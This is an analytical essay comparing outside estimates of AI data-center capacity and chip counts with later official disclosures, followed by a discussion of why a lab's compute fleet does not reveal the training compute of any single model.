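The disagreement is larger for 2027. SemiAnalysis had forecast 43 GW of new capacity, but Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter said on a podcast that this was too high and that his "hunch" was about 25 GW. On October 19, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues responded with a forecast of 50 GW.

SemiAnalysis does not label the 43 and 50 GW as US figures, and it presents them as part of a discussion of the global buildout. Its June forecast for the United States supports a global reading. Growth from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030 is a doubling every two years, which gives

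$$21 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 30 \text{ GW}$$

for 2027. The remaining 13 to 20 GW would then be in other countries. If Gerstner was thinking only of the United States, he and SemiAnalysis differ by about 5 GW. But he was commenting on SemiAnalysis's own data, so he more likely meant the same area, and then the two forecasts differ by a factor of two.

Gerstner gave no calculation, but SynMax's figures imply a similar number. In its *Vulcan Monthly Update* from about April 2026, SynMax estimated current capacity at 37 GW, apparently in the United States, and described a "clear potential" for it to double by the end of 2027. If about three quarters of the 14 to 16 GW that SynMax forecast for 2026 was still to come, doubling would require adding 25 to 27 GW in 2027. SynMax also warned that many projects with 2027 dates had not cleared any land.

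Sightline's figures for 2027 are weak evidence of delay. In April 2026, 21.5 GW had been announced for 2027 but only 6.3 GW was under construction, according to CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026). A data center that is due in late 2027 and takes 12 to 18 months to build did not need to be under construction in April 2026.

More recently, SemiAnalysis published images of 40 campuses that it expects to add more than 24 GW in 2027. It says most of them are over halfway done, with cooling and electrical equipment installed outside. It counts 60 GW under construction in all. A chip shortage could leave some finished buildings empty, but if those 40 campuses open on schedule, Gerstner's 25 GW would leave less than 1 GW for all other sites.

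## How outside estimates have compared with official figures

The fairest test of an outside estimate is to compare it with an official figure that the company later publishes for the same quantity and date. Few estimates can be compared with a later official figure at all, and in most of those comparisons the two figures differ in date or definition. Each ratio below is the outside estimate divided by the official figure, so a ratio above 1 means the outside estimate was higher.

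### Colossus 1

SpaceX's older Memphis site is unusual because the local utility has published power figures for it. In May 2025, Memphis Light, Gas and Water said that xAI was receiving 150 MW there and had requested another 150 MW, which the utility expected to supply that fall. The Federation of American Scientists compares the combined 300 MW with Epoch AI's cooling-based estimates of roughly 200 to 500 MW and finds them consistent. These estimates are 0.67 to 1.67 times the utility's total. A range that wide would also have been consistent with 220 MW or 480 MW, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

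The two figures also measure different things. The utility reports what the grid supplies, while the cooling equipment indicates what the whole site can use, and xAI had gas turbines as well. The chips give a third figure. With Epoch AI's values for IT power per chip, the 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell GPUs that the company has reported need

$$200{,}000 \times 1{,}453 \text{ W} + 30{,}000 \times 2{,}090 \text{ W} \approx 353 \text{ MW}$$

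of IT power, or 424 to 494 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. The cooling-based range includes this figure too, but only near its top. If the chip count is right, 300 MW was never the site's full power capacity, and an estimate of exactly 300 MW would have been too low.

The federation's guide also infers the capacity of a substation from its size. In July 2024 the utility labeled a satellite image of the site, giving 8 MW for an existing substation and 150 MW for a planned one. An image from October 2025 shows a third substation about as large as the planned one, so the guide infers another 150 MW. The utility's own figures are 142 MW from the second substation and 150 MW from the third. The ratio for the third is 1.0, but the estimate relied on the utility's figure for the neighboring substation, and the utility had announced the third substation's capacity five months before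 the October image.

### Colossus 2

On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that Colossus 2 was operational, called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and said it would grow to 1.5 GW in April. Epoch AI replied two days later, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), that a satellite image showed about 350 MW of cooling capacity, or about 35% of Musk's figure. That was too little to run the advertised 550,000 Blackwell GPUs at full power, even in winter. Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1 GW in May.

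SpaceX filed its prospectus on May 20. The amended version of June 1, SpaceX's *S-1/A*, gives the two Memphis sites together "approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power" and adds that they have further power for data center operations. It doesn't define compute power, but it lists the power of individual clusters, which makes the meaning fairly clear:

| Cluster | GPUs | Compute power | Power per GPU | Epoch AI's server power per GPU |
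|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first | 100,000 H100 | 130 MW | 1,300 W | 1,275 W |
| Colossus 2, first | 110,000 GB200 | 210 MW | 1,909 W | 1,833 W |
| Colossus 2, second | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | 2,000 W | 1,944 W |

SpaceX's values are only 2 to 4 percent above Epoch AI's figures for the servers alone. Compute power therefore probably excludes cooling, as well as the network switches and other equipment that count toward IT power.

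Growth between January and May can reconcile Epoch AI's reading with the prospectus. At SpaceX's own power per GPU, all of Colossus 1 comes to about 317 MW of compute power, which leaves 683 MW for Colossus 2 in May. In January only the first cluster of 210 MW was running, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 would have had to add 473 MW in the 123 days between Musk's post and the prospectus:

$$\frac{473 \text{ MW}}{123 \text{ days}} \approx 3.8 \text{ MW per day}$$

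SpaceX says it brought the second cluster online in 64 days, an average of 3.4 MW per day. The required pace is only about 12 percent faster.

Growth in capacity cannot explain the difference between Musk's post and the prospectus. If Colossus 2 alone had 1 GW of compute power in January, the two sites together had about 1.3 GW, a third more than SpaceX reported four months later. Musk may have been counting both sites and their cooling, but on the figures above, that would still give only 0.7 to 0.8 GW of facility power.

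Another defense of the post rests on the prospectus's glossary, which defines "gigawatt-scale" infrastructure as "designed to generate, transmit, or consume approximately one gigawatt" or more. A site can meet that definition long before it has a gigawatt of running chips. If Musk meant the design, the post was defensible but gave readers no information about how much capacity was running in January.

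Epoch AI's estimate of 350 MW was also too high for the chips that were running. The first cluster's 210 MW of server power corresponds to about 239 MW of IT power, so the estimate was 1.46 times the IT power, probably because SpaceX had installed cooling for the second cluster before its chips were running. Cooling capacity is an upper limit on what a site can run, and Epoch AI used it that way. Even a 50 percent error in the estimate would not have made the claim of 1 GW correct.

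The forecast for May was largely accurate. The 683 MW of compute power implies 779 MW of IT power, or between 934 and 1,090 MW of facility power, so Colossus 2 was close to 1 GW by late May on the company's own figures. Musk promised 1.5 GW for April, but Epoch AI now projects that the site will reach it in February 2027.

### OpenAI at the end of 2024

For OpenAI, an outsider published a number long before the company did. In an online discussion in late 2024, a commenter started from press reports suggesting that OpenAI would spend about $6 billion on computing that year. At $2.50 per hour for an H100, that pays for

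$$\frac{\$6 \text{ billion}}{8{,}766 \text{ hours} \times \$2.50} \approx 274{,}000 \text{ H100s}$$

on average over the year. Since OpenAI was growing, the commenter guessed that it was using about 400,000 by then.

OpenAI later disclosed that its power at the end of 2024 was 0.6 GW. Epoch AI converts this to 384,000 H100e (386,000 in its first data release), with a 90 percent interval from 276,000 to 485,000. The ratio between the outside estimate and Epoch AI's figure is 1.04, which is surprisingly close for an estimate made with a few lines of arithmetic from a newspaper story.

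Some of that accuracy was luck. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's capacity grew from about 103,000 to 386,000 H100e during 2024. If it grew at a steady exponential rate, its capacity at the end of the year was 1.8 times the average:

$$274{,}000 \times 1.8 \approx 493{,}000$$

Epoch AI's spending-based model uses a later report that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024. Its median estimate for the end of that year is 506,000 H100e, with an interval from 297,000 to 773,000. The two calculations based on financial figures therefore give about 500,000, while the one based on power gives 384,000. The commenter's estimate was close to the lower figure because it cautiously assumed much slower growth.

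The official figure in this pair is also uncertain, because OpenAI disclosed gigawatts and Epoch AI converted them to a chip count. If the 0.6 GW was facility power, which Epoch AI considers unlikely, OpenAI had only about 274,000 to 320,000 H100e at a peak PUE of 1.4 to 1.2. The ratio would then be between 1.25 and 1.46.

### Later figures for other labs

Another informal estimate from late 2024, which covered several companies, was that xAI would have 200,000 to 400,000 Blackwell GPUs by the end of 2025. The writer had already allowed for exaggeration by Musk, who had spoken of 300,000 by that summer. xAI's later disclosures add up to 140,000, with 30,000 at Colossus 1 and 110,000 in the first cluster at Colossus 2, so the estimate was 1.4 to 2.9 times the disclosed total. If the second cluster at Colossus 2 was already running by New Year, which is possible but unlikely, the total was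 250,000, within the estimated range.

The same writer estimated that Nvidia produced about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2023 and 4 million in 2024. Jensen Huang later said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs by October 2025, excluding China. Chinese sales explain some of the gap, but Nvidia kept selling Hoppers for most of 2025, so the writer's total of about 5 million by the end of 2024 was probably too high. An outsider can make a good estimate for one lab and still misjudge the whole market.

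Anthropic has no official capacity figure for the end of 2024. The informal estimate put its computing costs that year at about $2 billion, 80% of the $2.5 billion that The Information later reported. Epoch AI uses the reported spending to estimate that Anthropic had 209,000 H100e at the end of the year, with an interval from 145,000 to 298,000. Because this figure is also an estimate, it can't be used to check the informal one.

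OpenAI's memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's 1.9 GW. But Anthropic reportedly spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. If capacity were proportional to spending, Anthropic would have had about 0.8 GW. Epoch AI suggests that the two figures may differ because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or because it paid less for chips designed by Amazon and Google.

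The higher figure is easier to believe. Amazon's Indiana campus alone had more than 0.6 GW of IT power in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. If Anthropic was its only user, a total of 0.8 GW would leave less than 0.2 GW for all the Nvidia and Google chips that Anthropic rented, and for any Trainium chips elsewhere.

Anthropic's prospectus offers an indirect check. Its computing costs for the third quarter of 2026, converted at plausible rental prices, imply an average of about 1.8 to 2.1 GW. Starting instead from the 1.4 GW in OpenAI's memo, an analyst can add about 0.26 GW for the growth at the Indiana campus in the first half of 2026 and 0.52 GW for the chips Anthropic rented from SpaceX under the June terms:

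$$1.4 + 0.26 + 0.52 \approx 2.2 \text{ GW}$$

This is 4 to 21 percent above the figure based on spending. The comparison is encouraging but weak evidence, because one calculation starts with a competitor's guess, the other starts with assumed prices, and both depend on the estimated size of the SpaceX rental. The calculation that starts with the competitor's guess also leaves out any other capacity that Anthropic added.

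Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips was 1.8 times the 1.4 million that Amazon disclosed a month later. This is the largest known error in a published count of chips already in use.

### CoreWeave's 1.7 gigawatts

SemiAnalysis forecast that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026, which matches CoreWeave's own guidance. But the guidance is also a forecast, and SemiAnalysis publicized the match in June 2026, before either could be checked against the year-end figure.

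The forecasts may match because both are right, because both rely on the same delivery dates from the same developers, or because SemiAnalysis adjusted its forecast to fit the company's guidance. Knuhtsen and colleagues do not say when they made the prediction, so readers can't tell whether it came before the guidance. They also don't define active power.

Predicting guidance is still useful to SemiAnalysis's investor customers, who can profit from knowing what a company will tell the market next month, whatever it eventually builds. But a lab that has rented the capacity needs to know whether the buildings will be running. SemiAnalysis's warning about Core Scientific, CoreWeave's supplier, is better evidence that it can predict this, because the warning contradicted the company's stated date.

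CoreWeave's fourth-quarter results, due in early 2027, will be the first actual figures to compare with the forecast. If the company reports about 1.7 GW, the forecast will have been accurate. But because the forecast equals the company's own guidance, its accuracy wouldn't show that the outside forecaster knew more than the company did.

### Oracle's New Mexico site

The Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is a better test because the forecasts disagree. Oracle, which will supply the site's computing to OpenAI, told investors on June 10, 2026, that it would deliver capacity there in the first half of 2027. Eight days later, SemiAnalysis published a forecast of 2029. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026), a site record updated on July 31, projects completion at the end of 2028.

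SemiAnalysis's date depends on the power supply. Cleanview found no public plans for a grid connection, so the campus needs fuel for its own generators. The developers first applied to build two gas plants with emission limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, just under the 250-ton threshold for a stricter permit. State regulators found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After about 7,155 public comments, the regulators postponed their decision from April to July and ordered a hearing.

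In late April 2026 Oracle withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. But the fuel cells also run on gas, which has to arrive through a pipeline that hasn't been built. The pipeline company had a contract to start service on August 15, 2026, and had asked the federal regulator for fast approval. In March the state refused to let the pipeline cross its land. In April the federal regulator's staff filed a protest because the project lacked a required approval from the state's historic preservation office. The deadline for resolving the protest passed on May 13, and the regulator opened a full review two days later. Knuhtsen and colleagues then moved their estimate for first power from 2027 to 2029.

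Epoch AI based its date on a stormwater permit that gives December 31, 2027, as the end of the related construction work, and added a year to be conservative. A high-resolution image from late June 2026 showed earthworks and structural work on the main buildings, but no finished roofs and no sign of active cooling. In April, Cleanview had reported no vertical construction.

The dates refer to different milestones. Oracle promised delivery to a customer, which might require only one finished building. SemiAnalysis forecasts when the site will first have power, and Epoch AI forecasts when all 1,750 MW of IT power will be complete. The two outside forecasts disagree by more than their dates suggest, because Epoch AI expects the whole campus to be running before SemiAnalysis expects any of it to have power.

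Construction alone would not rule out Oracle's date. Epoch AI usually allows 150 days after the roof is complete, so a building due by June 30, 2027, would need a finished roof by the end of January, seven months after the image. The gas supply is a much more serious obstacle. SemiAnalysis's case is the strongest of the three because it identifies a specific step that has to happen first and cites the regulatory filings. Its 2029 date is less certain because a faster review or another source of fuel could bring power sooner.

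None of the dates had arrived by early December 2026, so this pair can't yet count as a success for anyone.

### Estimates that already contain the disclosure

A close match is meaningless if the estimator used the official figure to make the estimate. Epoch AI's current record for Colossus 2 is a clear example. It lists 239 MW of IT power in January 2026, 490 MW in April and 946 MW in June. SpaceX's prospectus gives 210 and 220 MW for the first two clusters and "over 400" for the next phase. Multiplying the running totals by Epoch AI's standard IT overhead of 1.14 reproduces the whole series:

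$$210 \times 1.14 \approx 239$$

$$(210 + 220) \times 1.14 \approx 490$$

$$(210 + 220 + 400) \times 1.14 \approx 946$$

Comparing the 946 MW with the prospectus would therefore test only the overhead. Epoch AI discloses that it used the filing, and it also looked for other evidence. The cooling equipment in June suggested about 850 MW of IT power, and the generating equipment about 900 MW, for ratios of 0.90 and 0.95. These ratios are more informative, though the analysts already knew which result would match the filing. The additional 400 MW was also still only planned when SpaceX amended the prospectus on June 1, so part of the "official" figure for June is an inference.

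An earlier image, from September 8, 2025, may allow a better comparison. It shows 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for 200 MW by Epoch AI's calculation. The first cluster came online by about October and needed 239 MW of IT power, according to the later disclosure. The estimate is 84% of the disclosed figure, and workers may have added chillers between the two dates. But Epoch AI has since revised the record, so 200 MW may not be its original estimate.

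The same disclosure can also feed into several datasets. Epoch AI's figures for the chips xAI owns and for the chips it uses both rest on Epoch AI's data-center records, which draw on xAI's statements. Similar numbers in all three datasets and in the prospectus may therefore come from a single source. Epoch AI's figure of 100,000 H100e for Colossus 1 in September 2024 matches the prospectus exactly, but xAI had announced that number itself.

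Informal estimates have the same problem of relying on company disclosures. The late-2024 writer took the figure of 600,000 H100e for Meta from the company's announcement. Nvidia's revenue from Microsoft seemed to be 25 to 50 percent larger than its revenue from Meta, so the writer estimated 750,000 to 900,000 H100e for Microsoft. The Meta figure can't be tested against the announcement it came from, and any error in that announcement also affects the Microsoft estimate.

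Using company disclosures gives the best current number, and Epoch AI's database would be worse if it ignored a prospectus to keep an estimate independent. But testing the estimation method requires dated estimates that nobody changes after the company publishes its figure. Epoch AI produced one when it publicly answered Musk's premature post four months before the prospectus.

### When the official figure is the weaker one

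Official figures are least reliable when they describe construction that outsiders can see. Examples include Khazna's claim about the steel structures at Ajman and Musk's gigawatt claim, neither of which was in an audited filing.

Official figures can also be hard to compare with estimates when their definitions are unclear. Epoch AI notes that companies have been inconsistent about whether they report the capacity of OpenAI's Stargate sites as IT power or facility power. For example, the developer Vantage gives 1.4 GW of IT power for its site in Shackelford County, Texas. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, that is 1.7 to 2.0 GW of facility power. An outside estimate of 1.8 GW of facility power could therefore be correct but look nearly 30 percent too high when compared with Vantage's figure.

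Some official counts cover only part of a site or go out of date quickly. At Southaven, Mississippi, where gas turbines power Colossus 2, environmental groups believed there were 33 turbines when they sued in April 2026. The state regulator then confirmed 46. Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May, 1.28 times the official number. Both counts may be correct, since the regulator was counting "temporary-mobile" turbines and the company may have added more before the images were taken. The images are the better source for the site's total power supply in mid-May.

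Official figures are usually more reliable than outside estimates for activity that has already taken place indoors. Amazon knows how many Trainium2 chips it has installed and Nvidia knows how many GPUs it has shipped, so satellite images can't improve on their counts.

### Too few pairs to measure accuracy

Leaving out forecasts, circular matches and official figures that are themselves doubtful, only four pairs give a reasonably fair test: the cooling at Colossus 2 in January, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2024, Amazon's Trainium2 chips and Nvidia's Blackwell shipments. Three of the four estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of the official figure. If outsiders normally came that close 90 percent of the time, the chance of exactly three successes in four would be

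$$4 \times 0.9^3 \times 0.1 \approx 29\%$$

If they managed it only 60 percent of the time, the chance would be 35 percent. The record so far therefore can't distinguish a very good method from a mediocre one.

The pairs are not a random sample either. Knuhtsen and colleagues list the delays that SemiAnalysis caught at Core Scientific and Nebius and its CoreWeave prediction, but no calls that turned out wrong. Only SemiAnalysis's clients can see all its forecasts. Epoch AI publishes more of its errors, including the one about Trainium2. People are more likely to remember and repeat a striking success, such as the OpenAI estimate, than the many forum guesses that missed. Companies also choose when to disclose. SpaceX described its clusters in detail when it was selling shares, and a company with less impressive sites might have said nothing.

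Most data centers have no official figure, so outsiders can only compare their estimates with one another. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI listed Amazon's Indiana campus as the first to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. In its prospectus, SpaceX claims to have the first gigawatt-scale training cluster, by its own generous definition.

| Quantity | Outside estimate | Official figure | What differs | Ratio | Value as a test |
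|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, power | 200–500 MW, from cooling seen in 2025 | 300 MW, May 2025 | Whole site against grid supply | 0.67–1.67 | Weak, because the range is so wide |
| Colossus 1, third substation | 150 MW, October 2025 image | 150 MW, May 2025 | Little | 1.0 | None, since it relies on an official figure |
| Colossus 2, Musk's claim | 350 MW of cooling, January 2026 | 1 GW, January 2026 | Musk did not define the gigawatt | 0.35 | Shows an error in the official figure |
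| Colossus 2, first cluster | 350 MW of cooling, January 2026 | 239 MW of IT power, from the May 2026 prospectus | Cooling installed before chips | 1.46 | Fair |
| Colossus 2, after expansion | 850 MW of IT power from cooling, June 2026 | 946 MW, from the prospectus | Official figure includes planned capacity | 0.90 | Partly circular |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 400,000 H100s, late 2024 | 384,000 H100e, from power disclosed later | Chip count against converted power | 1.04 | Fair, with some luck |
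| xAI's Blackwells, end of 2025 | 200,000–400,000, late 2024 | 140,000, from disclosures in 2025 and 2026 | Forecast against later count | 1.4–2.9 | Fair test of a forecast |
| Amazon's Trainium2 chips | 2.5 million, January 2026 | 1.4 million, February 2026 | Little | 1.8 | Fair |
| Nvidia's Blackwell shipments to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million, October 2025 | Little | 0.85 | Fair |
| CoreWeave, end of 2026 | 1.7 GW, published June 2026 | 1.7 GW, company guidance | Both are forecasts | 1.0 | None until the outcome is known |
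| Oracle's New Mexico site | 2029 (SemiAnalysis, June 2026) and end of 2028 (Epoch AI, July 2026) | First half of 2027, June 2026 | First power and full completion against customer delivery | 18–36 and 18–24 months later | None until the outcome is known |

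## Why a lab's capacity does not reveal its training compute

Some forecasters go one step further, from the chips a lab can use to the training compute of a single model, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) spent on training it. The formula has four factors:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips used} \times \text{peak operations per second} \times \text{utilization} \times \text{seconds of training}$$

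Utilization is the chips' average speed as a share of their peak speed. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips.

Labs seldom disclose any of the four factors. They don't say how many of their chips they used to train a model, or when training began. Even when the chip is known, its peak speed depends on the number format, which labs rarely disclose. An H100 can perform up to 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers but only about half as many on 16-bit numbers.

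Anthropic shows how little the size of a lab's fleet says about one model. Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.19 million H100e. If all of those chips worked on a single model at 40 percent utilization, they would perform

$$1.19 \times 10^{6} \times 1.979 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \approx 9.4 \times 10^{20}$$

operations per second, and would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 30 hours:

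$$\frac{10^{26}}{9.4 \times 10^{20}} \approx 106{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the figure of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. With 16-bit numbers, the same training would take about 59 hours.

No lab would devote its whole fleet to one model for long. But an outsider who knows only the size of the fleet can't rule out any of these cases:

| Share of the 1.19 million H100e | Length of training | Training compute at 40% utilization |
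|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 days | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 10% | 60 days | 4.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 120 days | 4.9 × 10²⁷ |

The largest is 200 times the smallest. Epoch AI notes that a lab with the equivalent of 1 million H100 chips could simultaneously train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

The fleet estimate is also nearly a year old, and Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

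### How labs divide their computing

Labs use much of their capacity for work other than training the models they release. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference (running finished models for users). In 2024, R&D took a larger share, and most of that R&D computing went to research and experiments rather than the final training of released models. Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other labs.

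Anthropic has spent a larger share of its computing budget on R&D. Epoch AI estimates that most of its computing expenses in 2025 went to research and training. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of that went to R&D, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers.

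10²⁶ operations cost very little compared with a bill of that size. They take thirty hours on 1.19 million H100e, or about 35 million H100e-hours. At $1.95 per hour, Epoch AI's estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024, that would cost $68 million, or 0.8 percent of the half-year's bill. If Anthropic had run all 1.19 million H100e at 40 percent utilization for those six months, they would have performed about 1.5 × 10²⁸ operations, enough for nearly 150 models at 10²⁶ each. So even an outsider who knew the lab's power and spending exactly could not tell whether it had trained a given model with 10²⁶ operations or ten times as many.

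Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they allocate their computing, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports two figures from that snapshot, for the week of July 13 to 20, 2026: safety work took about 6 percent of the company's AI R&D computing, and AI-driven research and development took about 12 percent. These are shares of R&D computing, not of the whole fleet, and they don't separate a model's final training from the experiments that precede it. Anthropic also expects its numbers to shift if labs agree to slow down, which would change how computing is divided without changing capacity.

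*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every workload with its GPU-hours and publish the totals by category, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. The published totals would not give the training compute of any one model, but an auditor with access to the log could probably work it out.

### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

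On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave outsiders a rare check on their estimates of training compute. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, made the same points on X.

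The statement is narrower than some of the coverage suggests. It applies only to most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026. Those include models that "pushed the frontier of capabilities", but the largest ones could still be exceptions. The statement doesn't cover the three unreleased models on Kaplan's charts or other labs' models. It also gives an upper limit but no total for any named model, although McCandlish's version adds that many used considerably less. Faisal (2026) writes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the models used "far less than outside estimates assumed", which is a stronger claim than saying that the estimates were typically too high.

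A training figure also depends on what counts as training. McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes post-training, the later stage in which a lab uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to write code, solve problems and behave as an assistant. Experiments are counted separately. Some work is hard to assign to either category, such as training a large model whose output then helps to train a smaller one.

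An executive's article is a much weaker form of official disclosure than an audited filing. The statement also supports a position Anthropic already held. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the company has argued since June that the legal threshold for large developers should fall to 10²⁵ operations. But Anthropic knows how much compute it used, and no outsider has better evidence.

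Kaplan explains the low totals by arguing that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations on a single model, though he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If he is right, estimates of training compute based on a model's performance will tend to be too high.

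Benchmark scores can mislead analysts about the size of a pretraining run. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. An analyst who took the rising scores as a sign of larger pretraining runs would probably have been wrong, although total compute may have grown somewhat because reinforcement learning uses compute too. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

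The relationship can also change over time. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* cites an assessment by METR, an independent evaluator, which found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measured capability did not speed up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

### How one estimator revised his guess

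Vladimir Nesov, who posts estimates of model size and training compute on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After the statement, he posted a comment on another user's thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), working out what might have gone wrong.

Nesov had relied partly on Anthropic's cost of serving the model, which its prices and profit margins help to reveal. That cost depends on how fully the chips are used while serving customers and on the number of active parameters, the numerical weights a model uses to process each token (a word or part of a word). A large model on well-used chips can cost the same per token as a smaller model on poorly used ones.

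The size of the model then leads to its training compute. By a standard approximation, training takes six operations per active parameter for every token of training text. Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens of text for each:

$$6 \times (650 \times 10^{9}) \times (120 \times 650 \times 10^{9}) \approx 3.0 \times 10^{26}$$

Nesov assumes that a lab trains a larger model on proportionally more text, so halving the number of parameters also halves the amount of text and cuts training compute to a quarter.

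To get below 10²⁶, Nesov first considered a model half as large, which would fit the profit margins only if the serving chips ran at about 30 percent utilization instead of 60 to 70 percent. He settled on smaller changes to several assumptions:

| | Active parameters | Serving utilization | Parameters divided by utilization | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original guess | 650 billion | 0.65 | 1,000 billion | 120 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
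| Half the size | 325 billion | 0.30 | 1,083 billion | 120 | 7.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Revised guess | 450 billion | 0.40 | 1,125 billion | 60 | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

The fourth column, a rough index of the cost of serving one token, varies by only about 13 percent, while training compute varies by a factor of four. The original guess assumed too large a model and too high a utilization. These errors offset each other, so the guess fit the financial evidence and neither error was visible in it.

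Nesov also changed the number format from 8-bit to 16-bit and halved the hardware, from about 50,000 H100s to about 25,000. Training would take a little under three months in both versions at 40 percent utilization, so half as many chips, each performing half as many operations per second, would do a quarter of the work. The original guess therefore overstated chip time by a factor of two, and the format change accounts for the rest of the fourfold difference. Changing the format alone would have lowered the estimate only to 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

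Nesov chose the new numbers to fit the statement, which doesn't mention the Opus 4 models by name, so their agreement with it is not evidence that they are right. Other combinations would also fit. He thinks Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

Forecasts built on the old assumptions also have to change. Nesov had expected pretraining a leading model in 2027 to take 6 × 10²⁷ 8-bit operations. He now expects about 1.5 × 10²⁷ 16-bit operations for the large model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January. He also guesses that training methods introduced in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third, so an estimator who didn't know about them could overestimate training compute by a factor of three for that reason alone.

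### Why the power estimates are a separate matter

Estimates of training compute like Nesov's draw mainly on prices, model size and performance. None of the assumptions he revised came from a satellite image, a permit or a count of cooling fans, so errors in these estimates do not show that estimates of a site's power are wrong.

We can't use Kaplan's statement to test the capacity estimates either. If Anthropic had the 1.19 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates, its whole fleet would need 30 hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. It would need 59 hours if its capacity were half the estimate, and 15 if it were double. All three times are short enough for a lab to train many models of that scale in a year.

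A forecaster who started from capacity could still have badly overestimated training compute. If they assumed that Anthropic gives each new model a fifth of its chips for 90 days, at 40 percent utilization, they would get about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, 15 times the ceiling that Kaplan gave for most of the year's models. Even if their estimate of the fleet were exactly right, their assumptions about share and duration would be wrong.
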